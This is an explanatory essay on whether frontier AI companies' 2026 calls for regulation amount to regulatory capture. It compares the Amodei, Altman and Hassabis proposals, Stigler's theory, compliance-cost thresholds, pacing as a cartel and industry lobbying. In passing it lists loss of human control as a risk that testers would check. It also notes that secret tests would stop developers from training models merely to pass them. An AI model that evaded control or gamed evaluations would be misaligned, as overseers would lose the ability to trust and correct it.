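# Regulating an industry that considers its own product dangerous: regulatory capture and self-regulation in frontier AI

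## The companies' warnings and the terms of the dispute

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several say their products could cause catastrophes and ask governments for rules. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, answered that Anthropic's plan was obvious "regulatory capture", a set of rules that only large companies, not startups, can afford to follow.

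The three requests differed a good deal in strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a federal law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, mainly addressed other developers. It proposed that they agree on limits to how capable "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

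Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, asked for the least, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and dangerous capabilities stay out of the hands of bad actors. A company could accept all four without capping its models' capabilities.

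### From the Senate hearings to the end of 2026

The public requests for regulation go back at least to the spring of 2023. That May, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," in testimony covered by CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*. He proposed a new agency to license the development of large models, along with independent audits and tests. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called this a smart maneuver, since a company that expects regulation may as well welcome it and help shape it. In July, Amodei warned the same subcommittee that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce. According to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he said the medium-term risks had an "alarming combination of imminence and severity", and he too urged legislation.

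Congress did not act, and the companies' requests changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he praised American entrepreneurship and said that "none of this is rocket science"; Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years before. During those years, Anthropic asked for less than a licensing agency. It backed state laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents because, as Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law written too early might have missed them.

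That essay came out in June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how good frontier models had become at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within about five weeks, all three chief executives (Hassabis still held that title at Google DeepMind) had each published a plan modeled on an existing regulator.

- Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers and can ground them afterwards. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release.
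- Altman, in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposed a US-led international forum. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors into civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the forum would make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Loss of access would therefore be the main penalty.
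- Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerages. The brokerages pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

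Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarized the disagreement among the three men as whether the government should be the sole final referee. Hassabis's answer got attention in Washington. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report from three days after his essay that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the new body at work "before year-end".

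On 12 September Amodei went further and called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction. The administration did not support it. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and Sacks said, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." At the White House on 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

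By early December Congress had still passed no binding law on frontier AI, but the government had intervened case by case. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government approved. Officials were improvising, and no statute specified in advance what a developer had to show before a release.

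### Why these warnings are hard to interpret

Companies have asked for regulation before. In George Stigler's classic 1971 economic account of capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. Frontier AI companies are unusual in asking for regulation on the grounds that their own product may be catastrophically dangerous.

Tobacco companies, by contrast, played down the dangers of their product. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, describes a meeting of the heads of several cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after scientists had published findings that might lead the government to curb smoking. The executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the industry's standard reply. Nuclear companies, which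 do run a risk of catastrophe, also played it down.

Governments knew which way self-interest biased a cigarette maker's claims about its product. Denying harm protected sales, so a denial was weak evidence, while an admission would have been credible because it would have cost the company money. A frontier AI developer's warning is harder to judge because it could bring restrictions that cost the company a lot of money, but it also promotes the product as powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot meet.

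Kayser-Bril sees the warnings as a diversion. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, harms that AI was already causing. Then executives began to talk about human extinction. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating their language and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. This sequence fits the theory, but it fits sincere alarm about as well. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they saw the message working and kept going. The theory also explains the events of 2023 better than those of 2026. A company that only wanted to escape present rules would have little reason to ask for a federal power to block its own releases, unless it expected the request to fail.

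Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which counts somewhat against the idea that he invented the concern to suit the company. But someone who sincerely fears a technology can still draft rules that happen to fit their own company, so examining what the rules would do is more useful than judging the drafter's sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. He also observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

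### What counts as regulatory capture

Sacks used "regulatory capture" for rules that burden small companies more than large ones. Researchers define it more broadly. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

A company can influence policy without capturing it. Anthropic says it helped to pass SB 53, the California law that makes frontier developers disclose their safety procedures. If that law is good for the public, Anthropic's influence on it was not regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues go further and call some industry participation desirable, since it gives regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

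A bad policy alone does not qualify as capture either. Suppose the country needs a federal AI law and Congress fails to pass one because it can hardly pass anything. Senator Rick Scott made roughly this prediction in September, when he asked reporters whether Congress had even managed a budget. The public would lose, but no company would have caused the loss. If the same bill died because companies lobbied against it, that would be capture, even though the law would be the same in both cases.

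Under this test, Sacks's charge is a forecast, because Amodei's plan is not yet policy and has had no outcome. Proving the charge would require showing that the resulting law left the public worse off on balance and that Anthropic's influence was the reason. Wei and colleagues warn against calling a policy captured while it is still being debated. They also doubt the sincerity of some who make the accusation, because companies can use it against rules they dislike.

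The harder part of the test is deciding what the public interest is. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of them then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI, and asked what regulation should achieve. The experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews and innovation in only three. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a licensing law, including how many startups it would close, and still disagree about whether it is capture, because one cares more about startups and the other about preventing accidents.

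### What the companies know and governments do not

Governments cannot simply write the rules alone, because a regulated company knows more about its product than the regulator does. This information asymmetry exists in every regulated industry, but it is unusually large in frontier AI. Inspectors can walk around an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, whereas developers train their models inside data centers that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE noted of Altman's proposal.

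At the end of November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, according to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen summarize. The public learned of this first from journalists and then from Amodei, who confirmed part of it and said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A regulator with no staff inside the companies and no right to demand documents would have learned of it the same way.

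This asymmetry is a reason to involve the companies, because only they can explain what their models do. It also gives them their best opportunity to capture the regulator, because a regulator that relies on a company for facts can come to rely on its conclusions too. Hassabis's plan faces this difficulty. His standards body would begin by designing its tests in consultation with the developers, and would only later build up the skill to write its own secret tests, which developers could not train their models to pass.

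### The range of possible rules

People on every side of the dispute use "regulation" to describe arrangements that have little in common. The main ones range from unenforceable promises to a ban that lasts until an official lifts it.

| Form | Who writes the rules | What a company faces if it falls short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company, alone or with others | Bad publicity | The White House accord of September 2026 |
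| Self-regulation through an industry body | The member companies | Whatever penalty the members have agreed on | The shared capability limits that OpenAI proposes, if developers set up a body to run them |
| Disclosure law | A legislature | Fines for failing to publish or report | California's SB 53 |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, under an agency that can approve, change or override its rules | Fines or exclusion from the market | FINRA |
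| Approval regulation | A legislature or public authority | No permission to sell or use the product | FAA certification of aircraft |

The 2026 plans do not each fit a single row of the table. Hassabis's would start near the top and move down as the tests improved. Amodei's is usually described as the strictest because the federal government would have the power to block models from the first day. But the final stage of Hassabis's plan is stricter in one respect, because it would keep a model off the market until somebody approves it, whereas a power to block lets a model go on sale unless the government objects. An agency that is short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit will often do nothing, which would allow the sale under Amodei's plan and prevent it under the final stage of Hassabis's. Altman's 2023 proposal for a license to develop a model would apply before training, while most of the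 2026 proposals apply at release.

### Five views, and the facts that divide them

There are five main views on what governments should do with the companies' requests.

- Safety rules would protect the largest companies. Compliance has fixed costs that a giant can absorb and a startup cannot, so governments should be wary of rules that incumbents, the companies already established in the market, ask for. Sacks holds this view.
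- Industry influence mostly weakens the rules. Companies may speak in favor of regulation in general, but the law that emerges from their lobbying will be feeble, or there will be none. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about this than about excessive strictness.
- Developers are right to ask for binding law. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that do not, so only a rule that covers everyone lets any of them be careful.
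- The industry should regulate itself, with or without a supervisor. Expertise sits in the companies, and a body close to them can update its tests every few months, which a legislature cannot.
- A public regulator should be able to refuse permission. The people who profit from a release should not be the ones who decide whether it is safe.

Some of these are compatible. A law could be expensive enough to drive out small companies and still too weak to restrain large ones, in which case those who fear strict rules and those who fear weak ones would both be right. One can also accept the developers' argument for binding law but want somebody else to draft it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) took a similar position. It recommended accepting the companies' offer to help set standards, but bringing government and civil society into the process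 and making the result enforceable.

Values account for part of the disagreement. A good deal of it is about facts:

- Can a threshold, meaning a level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies, spare small companies the cost? Amodei and Hassabis both propose to exempt models below the frontier.
- In which direction has industry lobbying moved AI bills so far?
- Can a government believe what a company discloses about its own product, and does it learn anything from what the company leaves out?
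- Does making companies prove safety before they sell, as drug makers must, produce better evidence, and how much delay does it cost?
- Will competitors police one another when an accident at one would hurt them all? Nuclear operators have tried this.
- Does a regulator keep its independence when it lets the manufacturer carry out the checks, as aviation regulators do?
- Do outside evaluators find less when the company they examine chooses and pays them?

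## The view that safety rules would protect the largest companies

If the fixed costs of compliance fall hardest on startups, a government that adopts the rules frontier developers ask for will protect them from competition, even if everyone who drafts the rules means well. Economists had worked out most of this reasoning by the early 1980s, using examples from oil, trucking and liquor.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

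Stigler's argument in *The theory of economic regulation* starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the government for cash, but Stigler observed that industries with political influence usually seek other benefits. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. But a cash subsidy attracts new companies, which then claim a share of it, while limits on imports or new competitors keep the benefit for existing companies. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

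He drew examples from the regulators of the time. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959.

Rules with a respectable public purpose could work the same way. Weight limits on trucks protect roads, but road damage can't explain why Texas and Louisiana set two different limits in the early 1930s. Trucks that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds of cargo, while trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000.

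Voters put up with this because the losses are spread across millions of people while the gains go to a few companies. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $2 a year and brings five companies $120 million each. Few people would spend a day studying a bill to save $2, but each company would spend millions to get it passed. A legislator who votes against the companies angers all five and gets little thanks from the public. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies it to technology and expects the largest companies to shape the laws meant to restrain them. Frontier AI seems to fit the theory well because it has only a handful of developers, all very rich.

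Stigler overstated his theory when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists that claim first among its weaknesses. His own statistical results were mixed. They explained state weight limits on trucks fairly well, but more than half of the effects he estimated for the licensing of professions were statistically insignificant. He also found that organized customers could delay the laws an industry wanted. Veterinarians got licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to resist. Opponents of AI rules, including investors, rival developers and people in the White House, are organized too, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that the companies asking for a law will get one.

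A milder version of this view, which is harder to dismiss, is that even rules with good effects on balance can reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) attributes it to the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a drug works is easier for a large company than for a small one, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market. This can happen without anyone plotting it, and it isn't capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, since the public may still benefit overall.

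### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He found that many regulators already knew the economics he had expected to teach them. He was more puzzled that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them.

Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* illustrates this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed. The Baptists' argument gives politicians a good public reason to vote for the laws. The two groups never have to meet, and the Baptists can be sincere.

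In the AI version, safety researchers and campaigners are the Baptists and the largest developers are the bootleggers. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a Sunday closing law leaves the bootlegger's own business alone, whereas Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic before almost anyone else. Only companies too small for his plan to cover could carry on selling freely.

Another of Yandle's examples fits better. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers secured a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as theirs, so they didn't have to change anything to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state AI bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing. If a law requires a safety framework and the leading developers already publish one, the law adds almost nothing to their costs, but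 a newcomer must bear the full cost of complying.

### Fixed costs and what an exemption changes

Sacks applied this reasoning to Amodei's plan on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He added that the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

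The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June shows what such costs might include. A developer would have to test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an outside evaluator, and run a security program to protect against intruders and insiders. A company with a tenth of the customers would need nearly as many staff to do this.

Suppose compliance costs a company $20 million a year. California and New York impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a useful comparison is between a law that covers every company and one that exempts those below that threshold.

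| Company's annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $68 billion ($17 billion a quarter) | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The smallest company would probably close without the exemption. Because companies below the threshold are exempt, the $20 million cost is at most 4% of any covered company's revenue. That is still more than a hundred times the largest company's share, which is a disadvantage, but a company could survive it.

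The exemption also means that a company takes on the whole $20 million cost at once when it crosses the threshold. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million in sales to cover that cost. Some companies might stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a bigger company. But a startup that doubles its sales every year, as successful AI companies have done, would earn that extra revenue in about three months.

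The $20 million is an assumption, and the published estimates are for rather different laws. California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of a set of privacy rules that also cover automated decisions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, an analysis from AEI, a free-market think tank, reviews their figures. For one part of the rules, it gives a cost per business of $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, or 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, and well under a third of that in later years. These rules apply to far more businesses than a frontier law would and require far less of each. If a frontier law cost a company $300,000 a year, that would be 0.06% of revenue at the threshold, and Sacks's argument would hardly matter. If it cost $100 million, that would be 20%, and he would have a strong case.

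Some critics would avoid the fixed cost by relying on lawsuits. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson pointed out that an audit costs a startup as much as a giant, while liability grows with the harm a product does. Dickinson likewise prefers the general tort and contract law that courts already apply. But a company worth $50 million cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs billions, so the threat of a lawsuit would restrain a small company much less than a large one.

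### Whether the line protects newcomers

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in an August exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, citing the exemption in California's law as an example.

That law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that these duties cover five to eight companies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a smaller developer above the computing threshold must still publish a report when it releases or substantially modifies a frontier model, but the report covers things like the model's intended uses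 and how to contact the developer. On the figures so far, the exemption works as Amodei says.

It also fits an often forgotten part of Stigler's theory, that small companies carry more weight in politics than in the market. When the government divided the oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

But the newcomers most likely to overtake the leaders are not small in this sense, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars to develop. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though the magazine wrote that a handful might. Anthropic's framework would also cover a company with no revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The hypothetical $20 million would be less than 2% of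 that company's research budget, so that expense alone would not keep it out.

Delay could hurt a newcomer more than an established developer. While a regulator examines a newcomer's only model, the newcomer has nothing to sell, but an established developer can keep selling its previous version. Stigler cited a finding that federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent, partly because of the delay they caused.

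### Whether the line stays put

In October, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, Sacks conceded that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill set its computing threshold at 10^25 operations. According to figures in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that is about a hundredth of what leading models use.

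This would be a serious objection to a law that used only a computing threshold, but Anthropic's June framework adds a financial test. It covers developers that pass 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A startup with a large model and $50 million in sales would be exempt unless its research spending passed that limit.

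Sacks's point is stronger where he says "eventually." As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass any fixed computing threshold, leaving only the financial threshold to exempt small ones. Anthropic would raise the revenue threshold with inflation, but AI revenue has been growing much faster than prices. Companies that cross the threshold because their revenue has grown will at least have the money to pay for compliance.

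There will also be pressure to lower the compute threshold deliberately. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends measuring computing power partly because doing so spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. However, LawAI warned in comments to a California working group that better algorithms could make models below a threshold worth regulating. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, could do the same. Anthropic accepts that a test of what models can do may one day have to replace the compute threshold. Without an additional financial threshold, such a test would give startups no protection, because it would apply to any dangerous model regardless of who owned it.

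Someone must then decide when to change the definition, and Stigler would expect companies to lobby that person. New York lets its regulators write detailed rules, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California's process is slower, but a company that wants the definition changed has to ask for it in public.

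### Open and derived models

Thresholds help developers of open-weight models less. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so a developer that published a frontier model's weights would be subject to the rules for deployment.

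The main difficulty is that a safety rule can be much harder on open developers, for reasons that have little to do with money. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do that within hours, but one that has published the weights can't, because the copies are on other people's machines. An exemption for small companies wouldn't help a large open developer such as Meta. Erickson named Meta as the competitor most exposed to federal approval, and estimated that its open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

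Amodei maintains that his preferred form of pacing would help open-weight developers, since it would slow only the best models while others caught up. But he also supports testing open models as they approach the frontier, so the advantage would shrink just as they became real competitors. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous open models are. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. If those advocates are right, open developers would face a heavier burden because their models carry a greater risk.

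Sacks's complaint about small custom models has some basis in California's law. Many businesses train an existing model a little further on their own data. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that California counts this later training toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a modest adaptation of a very large open model could count as a frontier model. It is less clear whether the business adapting the model would count as its developer. If it did, a startup would still be exempt from the heavier duties, but a large insurer might not be, because California's revenue test counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, which would exempt most such businesses.

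### Pacing as a cartel

Sacks raised a different objection in September, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and Altman agreed. In a post that Erickson quotes, Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products can look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged this legal problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the discussions or at least enabled them.

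*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's other point, that a company does not need Washington's permission to slow down. He is legally right, because antitrust law restricts agreements, and a company that slows down by itself has not agreed to anything. Anthropic slowed down by itself when it delayed training its next model by six weeks. The companies answer that slowing down alone mostly gives the lead to a competitor.

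Stigler's theory strengthens the objection. Cartels are fragile because each member can gain by cheating, and Stigler observed that industries often want the government to hold prices up for them. A legal limit on the pace of AI development could help the leading companies in a similar way, because they could spend less on staying ahead of one another without worrying that a rival was cheating.

Whether a safety rule protects the leading company depends largely on what the rule limits. Suppose that the leader's models score 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's score 80. If nobody may improve by more than 10% a year, the challenger can never catch up while the leader uses its full allowance. If instead nobody may go above 110 until better safeguards exist, the challenger can catch up and eliminate the lead. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on capability resembles the ceiling,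 and Amodei says that he wants to leave challengers unconstrained. Letting competitors catch up would be unusual for a cartel. But a company could argue for a ceiling in public and then bargain for a growth limit when the bill is written, so the bill's wording deserves more attention than the company's public position.

The people who allege capture have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in young AI companies would save money if no rule passed, as would Meta. Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of his column and concluded that the campaign looked like capture. These facts don't refute the argument about fixed costs, but they are a reason to ask these critics which rule they would accept.

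### Critics who want more regulation

People who want AI regulated are just as likely to distrust the companies' motives, though they draw the opposite conclusion to Sacks's. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own way to organize safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

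Others who hold this view object to the warnings' focus on extinction. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it. Laws on present harms would cost the companies money at once, because they apply to products already on sale, while a law about future catastrophes may cost them little for years. Kayser-Bril also points out that neither a 2016 American government document on AI nor a 2021 European Commission one listed the collapse of society among the risks.

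Kayser-Bril's evidence about motive is weaker. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign that the letter had another purpose. He compares it with the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which he says Musk promoted to block a high-speed railway in California. But executives who truly feared the technology might also have kept building if they expected their rivals to ignore the moratorium.

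The distraction argument also assumes that lawmakers who attend to one danger neglect the other, but California addressed both. In September 2024 it changed its privacy law to let consumers opt out of automated decisions, among other things, and a year later it passed its frontier law. The privacy rules were much more expensive for ordinary companies. The state's economists expected them to cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year, spread over many firms, while the main duties of the frontier law fall on five to eight companies. Concern about fixed costs for small businesses is therefore a stronger objection to rules on present harms than to the rules Anthropic supported.

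## The view that industry influence mostly weakens the rules

Stigler's truckers and refiners wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. Companies can also use their influence over lawmakers to soften a rule, win an exemption, postpone a deadline or stop a bill. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose work Wei and colleagues drew on to define capture, calls this "corrosive capture".

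We have good reasons to expect industry influence to weaken AI rules. A strict rule costs an established company money, even if it costs a newcomer more, whereas a weak rule costs the established company almost nothing. Weakening a law is also easier than passing one. A federal bill has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

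Companies can also leave the opposition to trade associations. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A member company can therefore ask for rules under its own name while its association works against them. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

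### What policy experts described in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, a few of them in Europe. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example the experts gave |
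|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the United States an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding university labs |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI's disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
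| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as old and outdated |

Influence on the news media also came up in seven interviews. These counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting may lead the list partly because the category is broad enough to include a workshop for officials, a remark about China and a company's published safety policy.

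One of the experts feared exemptions for particular companies, and another feared that regulation would go no further than self-regulation. A European researcher said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Another European expert worried that companies would shift the duties from developers to deployers, the businesses that put a model to use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models the situation as a game, found that weak rules for deployers alone can make the technology less safe, even though deployers are closer to the customer. An intuitive reason is that a developer can spend less on safety if it knows the deployer must make up the difference. In the game, adequate standards for both produced more safety and better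 performance than no regulation. The game doesn't measure how often real companies behave this way, but it is a reason to look carefully at any bill that regulates only the uses of AI.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, which is the main fear of people who share Sacks's view. One of them, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That still seems right for anyone trying to build a frontier model. A think-tank executive argued instead that developers had no market to protect because they had not yet commercialized their products. That was reasonable in early 2024, but the leading developers now have large revenues, so new interviews might well find more concern about competition.

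Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. There was very little policy to capture at the time, and no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what informed people expected, but weaker evidence of what happened later. Excluding the developers' employees made it easier for interviewees to speak freely about the companies, but it also left out people who would have known what the lobbyists asked for.

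### Lobbyists, former officials and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites a count in which the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

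The case of Cédric O is more informative than the number of lobbyists, which doesn't show what they wanted and includes some who worked for companies with opposite aims. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees brought up his case independently. As a senior French official, O was known as a critic of the technology industry. He then joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

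Election money pushes more clearly toward weaker rules. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. By 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were backing a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Birhane, Angius and colleagues report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the fund pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Such a fund may also influence candidates it spends nothing on, because they can see how its spending affects others.

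Brockman later co-signed OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits. The two positions can be consistent, since a person can oppose legislation and still support an agreement among developers. But the super PAC is a reason to check the political spending of a company's leaders as well as the proposals they sign.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues tried to map the industry's influence more systematically. Seven researchers met every week for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, read the literature on tobacco, oil and drug companies, and drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture. They grouped these into five categories:

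- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
- market influence, such as setting technical standards through an industry consortium
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring existing laws or interpreting them in a self-serving way
- influence on public debate and on research

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built up during their own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select these, they filtered 24,629 search results by source, by words in the title and by hand, then sampled from the 181 that remained.

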